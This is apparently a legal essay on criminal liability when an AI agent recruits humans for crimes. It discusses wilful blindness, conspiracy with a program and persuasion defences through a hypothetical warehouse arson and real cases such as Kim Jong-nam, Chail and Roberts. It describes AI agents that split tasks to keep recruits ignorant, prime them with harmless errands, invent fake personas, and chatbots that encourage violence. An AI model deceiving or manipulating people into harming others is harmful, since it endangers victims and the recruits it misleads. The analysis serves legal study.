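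The best-known American decision on deliberate ignorance is *United States v Jewell*, from 1976. A stranger in Tijuana offered Jewell marijuana, then $100 to drive a car across the border. Jewell knew the car had a hidden compartment but said he did not know what was inside. It held 110 pounds of marijuana. The federal appeals court for the western states upheld his conviction, reasoning that people who deliberately avoid the truth are as much to blame as people who know it. Anthony Kennedy, later a Supreme Court justice, dissented, objecting that the trial judge had not told the jury to convict only if Jewell was aware of a high probability that the car contained drugs, or to acquit him if he honestly believed it did not.

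Where an offence requires knowledge of a fact, section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code accepts awareness of "a high probability of its existence", unless the defendant actually believes that the fact does not exist. The Code does not require him to have done anything to stay ignorant.

The Supreme Court added that requirement in *Global-Tech Appliances v SEB* in 2011. A manufacturer had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The court held that a defendant is wilfully blind only if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate action to avoid learning of it. The case was a civil patent dispute, but the court took the idea from criminal law, and federal courts have since applied the test in criminal trials. Judges still disagree about whether merely failing to ask can count as deliberate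 action.

English law has no general statutory definition of wilful blindness. In *Westminster City Council v Croyalgrange*, a 1986 case about an unlicensed sex shop, Lord Bridge said that a court may find knowledge where a defendant deliberately shut his eyes to the obvious, or did not ask because he suspected the truth and did not want it confirmed. Wilful blindness in England is therefore mainly a way of proving knowledge, and whether it applies to Ben depends on why he did not ask.

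None of these tests covers a recruit who was simply careless. Suppose a prosecutor says of Ben, "Any sensible person would have asked what was in the parcel." That may be a fair criticism, but it doesn't show what Ben himself knew. If the parcel smelled so strongly of petrol that nobody holding it could have missed the smell, the jury may conclude that Ben smelled it too, and that he knew what it meant. But they must reach both conclusions. If they think he missed the smell because he was tired, had a cold and was looking at his phone, they must acquit him of an offence that requires knowledge, even if they think he was foolish not to notice.

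Parliament can make carelessness enough for criminal liability, and it partly did so in the National Security Act 2023. Section 3 covers conduct that may materially assist a foreign intelligence service with activities relating to the United Kingdom. A person can be guilty if she knows that such assistance is reasonably possible, or if she "ought reasonably to know" it given what else she knows. The maximum sentence is 14 years. English prosecutors used the Act in the Leyton warehouse fire case.

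Suppose that a foreign intelligence service, rather than a storage company, was behind Ana's job. She knew that the client wanted pictures of a depot that ships military equipment to Ukraine and had asked when the guards changed shift, but she never connected these facts. Under the ordinary tests she lacks knowledge, because she never suspected anything. Under section 3, a jury could convict her if a reasonable person who knew the same facts would have realised what she might be helping. Dividing the task still gives her some protection, because the jury may use only facts she knew, and an AI agent can withhold the revealing ones. The Act does not apply to the warehouse case itself, because no foreign state was involved.

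### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

The killing of Kim Jong-nam is the closest real case to a recruit saying she had no idea what she was involved in, though its planners were human. On 13 February 2017 an attacker smeared VX, a nerve agent, on the face of Kim, the exiled half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur's airport. Kim died within two hours. Malaysian police arrested two women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam. *Judge Finds Conspiracy to Kill Kim With VX, Women to Testify* (Ng, 2018) summarises the prosecution's case that four North Korean men had recruited and trained the women and supplied the poison. The men left Malaysia on the morning of the attack.

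Both women said they thought they were making a hidden-camera prank show, and there was a good deal to support them. Free Malaysia Today's *Accused used baby oil in pranks, Jong Nam murder trial told* (2018) reports that a defence lawyer put it to a witness that Siti Aisyah had played pranks with baby oil at the airport on 3, 7 and 11 February, and that one of the North Koreans had paid her $550. Malaysiakini reported that on 7 February she wrote on Facebook about her "last day shooting" and her hope that her contract would be extended.

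Doan had already appeared in prank videos. BenarNews' *Video Shows Kim Murder Suspect Playing Prank in Hanoi, Defense Says* describes two from 2016, for which a Vietnamese YouTuber paid her about $13 each. It also describes security footage from Hanoi airport, dated eleven days before the killing, in which she ran up to a man and apparently touched his face. According to The Malaysian Insight (2018), she told the police that a man she called Mr Y had put an oily liquid on her hands and had told her that the target was an actor his company had hired.

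In August 2018 the trial judge, Azmi Ariffin, ruled that the prosecution had made out a prima facie case, meaning that its evidence was strong enough to require an answer from the defence. Ng reports that the judge rejected the prank explanation at that stage and inferred an intention to kill from the women's actions. They had aimed at Kim's eyes, where the poison would penetrate faster, had acted at the same moment, and had hurried to separate washrooms, in his view to get the VX off their hands. The Borneo Post's *Kim Jong-nam murder* (2018) adds that he thought their faces looked tense in the footage. He said it was for the accused to explain their conduct.

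Most of this evidence fits either account. Doan said she went to wash because the liquid was sticky and smelly. That explains her hurry, but it also shows she noticed that the liquid was different from the lotions she had used before. A prankster who has just grabbed a stranger in an airport may well look tense. It is harder to explain why the women aimed at the eyes, but a man directing a fake show could have told them to.

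Doan's conduct after the attack also counts against the judge's inferences. Two days after the killing she went back to the same terminal, where police arrested her. She said she had gone to film another prank, that nobody had paid her for the last one, and that Mr Y was not answering his phone. The lead investigator agreed that she had not thrown away the clothes she wore in the attack, including a shirt printed with "LOL". Someone who knew she had killed a man with a nerve agent would be very unlikely to return to the scene or keep the clothes. On this evidence an English jury could reasonably have doubted that Doan knew about the poison, and would then have had to acquit her of murder.

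No court decided the point. In March 2019 prosecutors withdrew the charge against Siti Aisyah without giving the court a reason. Free Malaysia Today's *Siti Aisyah freed on Indonesia’s request, says AG* (2019) reports that the attorney-general had agreed to a request from the Indonesian government. The judge refused her a full acquittal, so prosecutors could in theory have charged her again. The defence had disputed whether she was the woman in the blurred footage. DW's *Indonesian freed in Kim Jong Nam murder trial* notes that the evidence against her was weaker than the evidence against Doan.

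Doan's lawyers asked for the same treatment, but prosecutors refused. On 1 April, according to BenarNews' *Malaysia* (2019), she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of causing hurt by dangerous means, and the judge sentenced her to three years and four months from the date of her arrest. With the usual remission, she was free about a month later. The new charge was that she had intentionally injured Kim with VX, but her lawyers still maintained that she did not know what the substance was. Bernama's *Vietnamese woman jailed for causing hurt on Kim Chol* (2019) quotes the judge telling her that she could still have been acquitted if the trial had continued. But a murder conviction carried a mandatory death sentence, and an innocent person might well accept a few more weeks in prison to avoid that risk, so her plea is weak evidence of what she knew.

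The two women therefore left the case with different records for reasons that had little to do with what each of them knew. If their account is true, the planners had prepared them by having them put something on strangers' faces at airports before the day of the killing, without harming anyone. An AI agent could prepare a recruit in the same way, with a few real but harmless errands, and her experience would then give her good reason not to suspect the next one.

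Everyone who watched the footage in court also knew that the liquid was VX. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 how hard it is to set such knowledge aside. He gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had ended. They rated that ending as more likely than people who had not been told did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. A hurried walk to a washroom looks like an escape once the viewer knows about the poison. To judge the footage fairly, a jury would need to ask how the same walk would have looked on 11 February, when the liquid was baby oil.

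### What a warning sign is worth

The evidence against people recruited through a website will usually be that the listing contained a warning sign, such as a request to keep the job secret. Suppose that 17% of listings are abusive, in line with the share that Mehta and Deshkumar's rules flagged, and that the sign appears in 60% of abusive listings and 5% of harmless ones. The last two figures are assumptions, chosen only to show the calculation.

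Out of 1,000 listings, 170 are abusive, and 102 of those carry the sign. Of the 830 harmless ones, about 42 carry it. That makes about 144 listings with the sign, of which 102 are abusive:

(0.17 × 0.60) ÷ (0.17 × 0.60 + 0.83 × 0.05) ≈ 0.71

So a listing with the sign has a 71% chance of being abusive. If only 11.6% of listings are abusive, as the study's six classes imply, that chance falls to about 61%. It falls much further if the sign is common in harmless listings. Plenty of ordinary clients ask for discretion, and if 20% of harmless listings did so, the original 71% would fall to 38%.

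Neither the Model Penal Code nor *Global-Tech* sets a percentage for "high probability". A prosecutor could fairly argue that nobody should take a job with a 71% chance of being crooked. The defence could reply that the test is a substitute for knowledge, and that a belief with a 29% chance of being wrong is too uncertain to serve as one. The defence has the better argument, though a court could accept either.

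A more serious difficulty is that the 71% measures the chance of any abuse, while *Bainbridge* requires knowledge of the type of crime. Most of the abusive jobs on the site had nothing to do with buildings, and only 12 of the 35 classified listings involved reconnaissance. If the sign is equally common in every class, a listing with the sign has about a 24% chance of being a reconnaissance job, and the chance that it is preparation for arson must be much smaller. A worker who calculated all this correctly could still conclude that the job was probably not part of an arson.

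All the tests also depend on what the recruit believed, so a sign counts against her only if she saw and understood it. If it was in a paragraph she skipped, she was careless. If she read it but assumed that only 2% of listings were abusive, her own estimate should have been about 20%, even with the other figures unchanged. The calculation can help a jury judge how revealing a sign was, but it cannot show that Ana worked out the answer.

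### Ana and Ben

Ana is not guilty on the facts given. She accepted an ordinary fee for an ordinary photograph, and nothing suggests that she knew or suspected why the client wanted it. At her trial the jury would see her picture of the gate beside a picture of the burned warehouse, which would make hers look like part of an attack. But the fire had not happened when she took it. Many people photograph buildings for money, and the jury would be hearing about Ana because a death followed.

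Suppose the agent had also asked for close-ups of the lock and the positions of the cameras, and Ana had texted a friend, "Someone's going to rob this place," before sending the pictures. She would then have had a particular type of crime in mind and chosen to help with it. If a burglary had followed, an English court could convict her as an accessory to it. The court should still not convict her as an accessory to arson unless she had thought of fire as one of the possibilities. Since no burglary took place, the prosecution would do better to charge her under section 45 of the Serious Crime Act.

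Ben is also not guilty if the only evidence against him is that he asked no questions, but his case changes quickly as his suspicions grow. Suppose the parcel held fuel and the man who received it was planning a fire. The table shows whether a court could treat Ben as knowing about that plan.

| Ben's state of mind | Model Penal Code | Federal courts after *Global-Tech* | England |
|---|---|---|---|
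| He never thought about the contents | No | No | No |
| He thought a fire was possible but unlikely, and did not ask | No | No | Probably not |
| He thought a fire was highly likely, and did not ask | Yes | Doubtful, unless not asking was a deliberate way of avoiding the truth | Yes, if he did not want his suspicion confirmed |
| He thought a fire was highly likely, and told the agent not to explain | Yes | Yes | Yes |

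Where the table has a "yes", the prosecution must still prove that he intended to help and, in a state that follows the Model Penal Code, usually that he wanted the fire to happen.

The messages between Ben and the agent will probably be the best evidence of which row he belongs in. If he wrote "I don't want to know", the prosecution has most of what it needs. If he wrote nothing, it will have to rely on what he could see and smell, and on how much he was paid. A fee of $500 for a ten-minute trip would be some evidence that he suspected something illegal, but not that he suspected a fire. Jurors who think he believed the parcel contained drugs should acquit him of helping with the arson, because a drug delivery is a different type of crime.

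## Whether a person can conspire with an AI

Suppose the police had arrested Finn the evening before the fire and found on his phone an offer of money for burning down the warehouse, along with his reply, "Deal." If a human client had made that offer and meant it, an English court could convict Finn of conspiracy, because the offence is the agreement itself and doesn't require any preparation for the fire. But Finn's client was a program, so he may not have agreed with anyone.

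The law punishes agreements to commit crimes partly because groups are more dangerous than individuals. Members encourage one another, divide the work and find it awkward to back out. Conspiracy also matters once a crime has been committed, since some American courts hold each conspirator responsible for crimes that the others commit. A prosecutor with several recruits and no mastermind to put on trial would be tempted to treat the recruits as conspirators.

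### Why the other party has to be a person

Section 1 of the *Criminal Law Act 1977* applies to someone who "agrees with any other person or persons" on conduct that will involve an offence by at least one of them. As in the Computer Misuse Act, "person" does not cover an AI. Under section 2, there is no conspiracy if the only other party is the defendant's spouse or civil partner, the intended victim, or a child under ten. It would be odd for an agreement with a program to count when one with a young child does not. The Law Commission's *Conspiracy and Attempts* recommended keeping the exemption for children.

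A prosecutor might argue that Finn agreed with the storage company, which is a person in law, and that the agent merely spoke for it. *R v McDonnell* (1965) is an obstacle, because the judge held that a man who was solely responsible for running a company could not conspire with it, as only one mind was involved. Finn's case has the same problem, since nobody at the storage company knew about the fire.

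In England, it makes no difference if Finn thought he was dealing with a human, because he still had no second person to agree with. The Act does cover agreements to commit an offence that the facts make impossible, so two people who agree to burn down a warehouse are conspirators even if somebody demolished it the week before. That rule does not apply to Finn, because his offence was possible. Prosecutors also cannot charge him with attempting to conspire, because the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 excludes that charge.

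This could complicate cases that don't involve AI. Prosecutors often charge someone with conspiring with "persons unknown" and don't have to identify them. Under section 5(8) of the 1977 Act, a conviction can stand even if a jury acquits the only other alleged conspirator, provided the two verdicts are consistent. But there must have been another person. A recruit who took orders from an anonymous account can now suggest that an AI was running it, and if there is any evidence for this, the prosecution will have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

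American federal law also requires two people for a conspiracy. The best-known case is *Sears v. United States* (1965), decided by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for part of the South. Julian Sears, a sheriff in Georgia, took $250 a week from Dorsey Davis, a former bootlegger, to protect an illegal whisky still. Davis was a paid informer for federal agents. The court held that Sears could not conspire with an informer who secretly meant to wreck the scheme, since "it takes two to conspire". Judges still instruct juries on this rule, using model wording such as the Ninth Circuit's *11.7 Conspiracy—Sears Charge*.

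Unlike Davis, who was only pretending to agree, the AI agent in the warehouse case really was trying to get the building burned down. That difference can matter when the partner is human. In *Yip Chiu-Cheung* (1994), an appeal from Hong Kong, an undercover American officer had agreed to carry heroin to Australia in order to catch the dealers. The Privy Council in London upheld the conspiracy conviction of the man he had dealt with, because the officer had intended to go through with the trip. The reasoning in *Sears* therefore does not settle the case of an AI, and Finn's defence depends on the simpler point that a program is not a person.

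### The Model Penal Code's one-sided test

Lawyers call the English and federal rule bilateral because at least two people must really agree. Section 5.03 of the Model Penal Code is unilateral because it requires only that the defendant agree with another person, for the purpose of bringing about a crime. A man who agrees with an undercover officer to commit a murder is guilty of conspiracy under the Code even though the officer is only pretending to agree.

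A textbook chapter, *§ 29.06 "Plurality" Requirement*, gives arguments for and against the unilateral rule. The argument for it is that a man whose partner turns out to be a police officer is as dangerous and blameworthy as one whose partner is a real criminal. The argument against it is that if conspiracy is punished because groups are especially dangerous, that danger is missing when the only other member is working to stop the crime. The second argument is weaker when the partner is an AI agent, which can find the other recruits, pay them and tell each one when to arrive. Finn and a capable agent may be more dangerous than Finn and a friend. That is a good reason for a legislature to consider a new offence, but it doesn't allow a court to rewrite the existing one.

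If Finn knew he was dealing with a program, a court should acquit him of conspiracy, because the Code still requires "another person". A prosecutor could argue that the Code's definition of a person leaves room for additions, since it only lists what the word includes. He could also rely on a rule that New Jersey's section 2C:5-3 takes from the Code, under which it is no defence that the other party was "irresponsible", meaning not legally answerable for what he did. An AI is not legally answerable either, but the drafters were thinking of children and people with severe mental illness, who are persons.

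The defendant has a weaker case if he thought the client was human. He then had the same state of mind as a man who agrees with an undercover officer, and under the unilateral rule courts are meant to judge him by that state of mind. But the officer, unlike the AI, is a person. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if they charged an attempt to conspire, because under the Code attempts are judged by the circumstances as the defendant believed them to be. The charge is unusual, and not every state would accept it.

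Some state courts have read similar statutes narrowly. In *State v Pacheco* (1994), a deputy sheriff in Washington State had agreed to kill a man for $10,000, but his supposed accomplice was an informer. The state's supreme court overturned his conspiracy conviction because the agreement was not genuine. The legislature later amended the statute to remove this defence, and it could make a similar change for AI partners.

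| Who answered Finn's "Deal" | England | Federal courts | States that follow the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human who wanted the fire | Conspiracy | Conspiracy, once someone takes a step towards it | Conspiracy, in some cases only after such a step |
| An officer who meant to prevent it | Probably no conspiracy | No conspiracy | Conspiracy, subject to the same condition |
| An AI that Finn took for a human | No conspiracy | No conspiracy | Arguable, with attempt the safer charge |
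| An AI that Finn knew to be an AI | No conspiracy | No conspiracy | No conspiracy |

### Recruits who deal only with the agent

Even so, Finn might have conspired with Eli. Conspirators need not meet or know each other's names, and *Sears* shows how an intermediary can connect them. Johnson owned the still, and Wright worked for him. Sears never met either of them or heard their names from Davis. But a tape recording of one of the meetings in the woods showed that Sears knew Davis had other people working with him. The Fifth Circuit held that this was enough for a jury to find that Sears had conspired with Johnson and Wright. Although Davis could not be a conspirator himself, he could link people who were, and an AI agent could presumably do the same.

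Two people are not conspirators just because they deal with the same intermediary. In *Kotteakos v United States* (1946), a broker named Brown had obtained fraudulent government-backed loans for at least eight groups of borrowers, most of them connected only through him. Prosecutors charged everyone with a single conspiracy. The Supreme Court compared the arrangement to a wheel with Brown as the hub and the borrowers as spokes, but no rim to join the spokes together. It overturned the convictions because the jury had heard evidence of unconnected people's frauds and might have held it against each defendant. English judges reached a similar result in *R v Griffiths* (1965), where a supplier of agricultural lime had helped seven farmers make false subsidy claims. Each farmer had made his own agreement with the supplier and had no part in the others.

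Knowing that others are involved and sharing their aim can supply the rim, as in *Blumenthal v United States* (1947). Salesmen sold two carloads of whisky to tavern owners above the wartime maximum price. They did not know who the whisky's owner was and claimed to know nothing of his part in the scheme. The Supreme Court still upheld their convictions for a single conspiracy, because they must have realised that they were helping to dispose of one large stock and that other people were involved, and they all had the same aim. Brown's borrowers, by contrast, each wanted a separate loan and gained nothing from anyone else's.

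If the agent told Finn, "Someone will start a fire at the north end at two, so light yours at ten past," he would know that another person was involved and would be relying on him. If Eli had received a matching message, there would be a strong case that they had joined a common plan. A shared bonus, payable only if both fires took hold, would strengthen that case. An agreement needs at least two people who understand that they are part of the same plan, so it would not be enough for Finn to guess that the agent had hired other people, or for Finn to know about Eli while Eli knew nothing about Finn.

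The colleague would also have to be real. In AISI's exercise, an agent invented several online identities to put pressure on one maintainer. An agent could just as easily add Finn to a group chat with four accomplices it had invented. He would believe he had joined a gang, but in England and the federal courts this would not be a conspiracy.

Under section 5.03(2) of the Code, someone who conspires with one person, knowing that this person has conspired with others to commit the same crime, is guilty of conspiring with the others as well. This rule can link strangers through a human go-between but not through a program, because the defendant must first have conspired with "a person". If a program connected Finn and Eli, prosecutors would have to show that the two had agreed with each other, even if only tacitly. The Code is usually harsher than federal law on conspiracy, but on this point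 it could be more lenient.

### Answering for one another's crimes

In *Pinkerton v United States* (1946), two brothers, Walter and Daniel, had conspired to evade taxes on whisky. Walter committed the offences, some of them while Daniel was in prison, and there was no evidence that Daniel took a direct part in any of them. The Supreme Court still upheld Daniel's convictions for Walter's offences. Under the *Pinkerton* rule, a conspirator is guilty of crimes that other members commit to further the conspiracy, as long as those crimes were reasonably foreseeable.

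If Finn and Eli had conspired, Finn could therefore be guilty of Eli's arson, and perhaps of killing the guard if Eli's fire caused his death. Prosecutors would not need to show that Finn had helped Eli or foreseen the death. *Rosemond* requires an accomplice to have known about a gun early enough to walk away, but under *Pinkerton* a conspirator can be liable if he should have foreseen one. Such a rule is harshest on recruits when the agent has not told them what it is planning.

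Federal courts and some states apply *Pinkerton*. Other states and the Model Penal Code reject it. According to *§ 30.09 Model Penal Code*, another textbook chapter, the drafters saw no better way to keep liability for conspiracy "within reasonable limits". England has no such rule. After *Jogee*, an English court could convict Finn of Eli's arson only if Finn had intentionally helped or encouraged it.

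A recruit who wants to leave a conspiracy should tell the police. Under section 5.03(7), a conspirator who abandons the plan ends his part in it only by informing the authorities or the people with whom he conspired. If Finn tells only the agent that he is leaving, and the agent doesn't tell Eli, Finn hasn't met this requirement. To have a complete defence to the conspiracy charge, he would also have to stop the crime from succeeding.

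### Selling something to a criminal

Most recruits provide something small, such as a photograph or a delivery. Suppose Ben knew that his parcel contained fuel and handed it to Finn, who told him about the fire. Ben and Finn are both human and both know about the fire, but Ben may have wanted only his delivery fee. Three American cases show when supplying a criminal amounts to conspiring with him.

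In *United States v Falcone* (1940), the defendants had sold sugar, yeast and cans that ended up with illegal distillers. Some knew what the goods were for. The Supreme Court held that this did not make them parties to the distillers' conspiracy, since there was no proof that they knew of one. Three years later, in *Direct Sales v United States*, the Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order drug company that had sold a small-town doctor thousands of morphine tablets a month, when an ordinary doctor needed about 400 a year. A jury could infer that the company had joined in the doctor's illegal trade, because morphine was a restricted drug, the company had encouraged large orders with discounts, and the sales had continued for years.

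*People v Lauria*, the California case about the telephone answering service, was a conspiracy prosecution. The court held that a jury may infer that a supplier intends to further a crime if he has a stake in it. Sheppard gives the example of charging criminals a higher price. The jury may also infer this intent if the goods or services have no legitimate use, or if criminal customers make up an unusually large part of the business. The court suggested that the supplier's knowledge alone might sometimes be enough if the crime is serious.

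Other American authorities put more weight on purpose. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft of Report No. 12* (2017), a proposal for D.C. law, gives the example of a landlord who knows that a tenant will run a brothel or gambling den but is not a conspirator unless he wants the crime to happen. Under that approach, Ben is not guilty of conspiring with Finn if he charged his usual fee and left. A jury could convict him if he took five times the fee, promised to come back with more fuel and asked to be paid after the fire. In a state that follows *Lauria*, he would be at some risk of conviction even if he charged his usual fee and left, because arson is a far more serious crime than prostitution.

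A photograph of a gate is more like sugar, an ordinary good, than morphine, a restricted drug, so one ordinary sale gives a jury little evidence of criminal intent. Renting out an account verified in one's own name is more suspicious, since honest clients seldom need one. But however suspicious the transaction, the seller has no one to conspire with if the only customer is an AI.

### Finn and Eli

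On the facts given, Finn and Eli did not conspire with the AI, with each other or with the owner of the storage company. Eli's case is clearer because he knew his companion was a chatbot. However devoted he was to it, his promise to set the fire was not an agreement with another person under any of these rules. Finn could be charged with conspiracy in a state that follows the Code, but only if he thought the client was human. He and Eli did not conspire with each other because they set separate fires and neither knew about the other.

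The owner did not conspire with them either, because he asked only for a contract. If he had told the agent to find someone to burn the warehouse, the agent would have been his means of communication, like a letter. Finn's "Deal" would then have been an agreement with him, as long as Finn understood that a human client wanted the fire. They would not have needed to speak, just as Krook says a group of users can conspire with little or no contact. If the owner had read the messages halfway through and approved Finn's fee, he would probably have joined the plan. If he had said nothing and let the agent continue, he might have been reckless, but he would not have entered an agreement.

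### What prosecutors can charge instead

Prosecutors have little need for a conspiracy charge once the fires have started, because Finn and Eli are each guilty of arson if they had the guilty mind and no defence. The case is harder the evening before the fire, when Finn has said "Deal" and done nothing else. In England he has probably committed no offence at that point. Attempted arson requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", and a promise does not meet that test.

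The gap is short, though, because Finn commits an offence under section 3 of the Criminal Damage Act 1971 as soon as he buys petrol intending to use it on the warehouse. That offence carries up to ten years in prison. American states that follow the Code can often convict of attempt earlier than England can, because they require only a "substantial step", which may include scouting the site or collecting materials. Helpers such as Gita may face charges under the Serious Crime Act, which don't require an agreement. The police therefore lose a few hours or days in which they could intervene, but if they have found Finn's messages, they can watch him until he buys the petrol.

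An agreement between two people may not be a conspiracy if the agent is to commit the crime. Suppose Gita and a friend agree to let the agent use her account to break into the cameras. Section 1 of the *Criminal Law Act 1977* requires the agreement to involve an offence "by one or more of the parties to the agreement", and the agent cannot be a party. Prosecutors would have to show that Gita or her friend would personally commit a computer offence, for example by entering the password.

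### The danger of finding a conspiracy too easily

Prosecutors may be more likely to charge too many people with conspiracy than too few. They rarely have a recording of an agreement, so courts let juries infer the agreement from what people did. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission collected local court decisions under which a conspirator need not know who all the others are, agree to every detail, or play more than a minor part. The textbook chapter *§ 29.01 Conspiracy* reports critics' fear that people will be punished for what they said or the company they kept, and notes that governments have used conspiracy laws against strikers and political protesters.

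AI planning makes it unreliable to infer an agreement from coordinated actions, as courts commonly do. In *Sigers v. United States*, another whisky case, the defendants had dealt with the rest of the group through a go-between. The court inferred an agreement partly because they "knew exactly how to fit into the part they were to play". That inference is sensible when people have to talk to each other to coordinate. But an AI agent can coordinate strangers by timing their instructions, so Cara can switch off the alarm ten minutes before Finn arrives without ever having heard of him. If the agent's planning file listed seven names, seven tasks and a timetable, it would look to a jury like a plan the seven had made together, even though they hadn't.

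To infer an agreement fairly, a court would have to set the plan aside and look at what each recruit received and sent. The judge can help by ordering separate trials. In states that have adopted section 5.03(4) of the Code, if a jointly charged defendant asks for a separate trial, the judge must order one, or a separate verdict, where a fair decision on that defendant's guilt requires it. If Cara were tried alone, her jury would see one instruction to switch off an alarm and would have no reason to hear about Ben's parcel.

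## Persuasion, delusion and false beliefs as defences

Eli deliberately set fire to a warehouse, so he is guilty of arson unless he has a defence. He will probably say that his chatbot companion talked him into it. Persuasion alone is not a defence in England or the United States. Judges assume that an adult of sound mind makes his own decisions, even when a friend or lover urges him on.

The House of Lords kept to this rule even where someone had drugged the defendant. In *R v Kingston* (1994), a man who wanted material for blackmail drugged a 15-year-old boy and invited Kingston to abuse him, which Kingston did. Kingston was attracted to boys but said he would have controlled himself if the blackmailer had not secretly drugged him too. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction, reasoning that on this account another person's trick had produced his intention. The Lords restored it because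 he had still intended the abuse, even if a drug had weakened his resistance. Given that decision, judges are very unlikely to excuse a man because he kept using an app.

One reason for the rule is that almost any defendant could claim that somebody had manipulated him, and usually nobody has a record of the conversations. That reason is weaker when the conversations were with a chatbot, since the company often stores every message. The better reason is that people who are easily persuaded can still hurt others, and the prospect of punishment gives them a reason to refuse.

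Persuasion can still matter indirectly, by contributing to a mental illness or by creating a false belief that would justify the crime if it were true.

### Insanity, automatism and diminished responsibility

The English test of insanity comes from *M'Naghten's Case* (1843), which followed the killing of the prime minister's secretary by a man who believed the government was persecuting him. The defendant must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that a disease of the mind left him unable to know what he was doing or to know that it was wrong. In *R v Keal* (2022), a man who had attacked three members of his family while psychotic said the devil had made him do it. The Court of Appeal upheld his convictions for attempted murder and held that a defendant who knows his act is wrong is not legally insane merely because he believes he has no choice.

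American federal law is similar, but the illness must be severe and the defendant must prove insanity by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard. The Model Penal Code also excuses someone whose mental disease leaves him without substantial capacity to obey the law, so a man like Keal might have had a defence in a state that follows it. Loneliness and infatuation are not mental diseases under any of these tests.

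Some American courts also acquit a defendant who knew that killing was illegal but believed God had commanded it. A defendant who believed his chatbot was an angel might try to use this exception, but judges have kept it narrow. In *State v Crenshaw* (1983), a man who had killed his wife said his religion required a husband to kill an unfaithful wife. Washington's supreme court refused to apply the exception because he was following a creed, not a direct command from God.

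Automatism means that the defendant's mind was not in control of his body, as in a convulsion. Under the Model Penal Code, acts that result from hypnotic suggestion are also involuntary, so one person's words can occasionally make another's act involuntary. But someone who buys petrol, travels to a warehouse and chooses where to light it is controlling what he does, however devoted he is to the chatbot that suggested the fire.

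Diminished responsibility is an English defence that reduces murder to manslaughter. The defendant must have had an abnormality of mental functioning, arising from a recognised medical condition, that substantially impaired his understanding, judgment or self-control and helps to explain the killing. It is not a defence to arson. Eli would need it only if prosecutors charged him with murdering the guard, and they would then have to prove that he intended to kill or seriously injure someone.

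Psychiatrists have begun to report psychosis that appeared during heavy chatbot use. Antena 3's *O tânără, cadru medical, a ajuns la psihiatrie*, a Romanian news report based on a Live Science article, describes a 26-year-old Californian medical worker. After a 36-hour shift and another sleepless night talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, she came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother. Her psychiatrist, Joseph Pierre, said she had shown no sign of the belief before that night. Paul Appelbaum, a psychiatrist at Columbia University who did not treat her, warned that it can be hard to tell whether a chatbot triggered a psychotic episode or amplified one already developing.

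Uncertainty about whether a chatbot made someone ill matters a great deal if a family sues the developer, but much less if the person pleads insanity. The jury has to decide how ill he was when he acted, and the defence is available to him whether or not the chatbot caused his illness.

### Jaswant Singh Chail

Early on Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a metal mask and a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to attempting to injure or alarm the sovereign, having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill, so no jury considered insanity. But the judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence to decide how far his illness should reduce the sentence.

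Hilliard (2023), in *Rex -and- Jaswant Singh Chail*, found that Chail had conceived of killing the Queen earlier in 2021. By his own account, his main motive was to avenge the 1919 massacre at Amritsar. Chail had applied to join the Ministry of Defence Police and an army regiment partly to get close to the royal family, and he bought the crossbow on 9 November. He did not join Replika, an app for creating artificial companions, until 2 December. The judge's dates are hard to reconcile with Gizmodo's report that, according to prosecutors, Chail decided to act only after sharing his thoughts with his Replika companion, Sarai.

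Sarai did encourage him. On 5 December he told it he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. On 13 December he asked whether it thought he was mad, and it said no. On 22 December he wondered whether he could go after his target sooner than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right. On Christmas Eve he said he would die the next day. Sarai replied that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

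The chatbot had also told Chail on 11 December that his purpose was to live. In a police interview, he said he had remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds, realised he was not a killer, and walked up to the officer. Hilliard accepted that this was why Chail gave up. One of the chatbot's messages therefore helped to end the attempt, which complicates any argument that the chatbot was to blame for it.

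The three psychiatrists disagreed about almost everything else. Dr Hafferty, who had treated Chail at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, thought psychosis and depression had "critically impaired" his judgment and self-control. Dr Brown, who took over his care there, also diagnosed psychosis but thought it only arguable that Chail's conditions had impaired his ability to make rational choices to some extent. He said that a lonely and suicidal man would have been particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement.

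Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, did not think Chail had been psychotic. He saw Chail as an isolated, angry young man who knew he was talking to software, and pointed out that Chail had wondered whether Sarai loved him only because of its programming. Blackwood accepted that the chatbot might have strengthened Chail's intentions, but he did not think this or anything else made Chail less responsible.

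The judge, Hilliard, found that Chail was psychotic by Christmas Day and may have been since September. Chail had tested whether Sarai was real but had not accepted the results, and he believed he was talking to an angel through the app. Hilliard still held that Chail's responsibility was "significant", because Chail had formed the plan while he was well and the illness had attached to ideas he already had.

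Hilliard sentenced Chail to nine years in custody and a further five on licence, and ordered that he stay at Broadmoor until he was well enough to go to prison. Before giving credit for the guilty plea, Hilliard reduced the term on each of the three counts by about a sixth for mental disorder, from 80 months to 66, from 42 to 35, and from 96 to 80. He made no separate reduction for the chatbot's encouragement.

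### Tristan Roberts

Tristan Roberts, who killed his mother in North Wales in October 2025, used a chatbot for advice. The British radio station LBC reported that the court heard DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, had suggested using a hammer instead of a knife. According to *Rex –v- Tristan Roberts Sentencing Remarks* (Rowlands, 2026), Roberts had spent weeks buying weapons and researching how to kill and how to remove blood and DNA. He had also announced his plan on Discord, a chat platform.

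A psychiatrist found no abnormality of mental functioning that could have supported a defence of diminished responsibility, and Roberts pleaded guilty to murder. The judge imposed a life sentence with a minimum term of 22½ years, reduced from 27 because of the plea. He did not mention the chatbot when he passed sentence, and had no reason to, because Roberts had already decided to kill his mother and the source of a defendant's advice on a weapon does not reduce his guilt.

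### False beliefs that would justify the act

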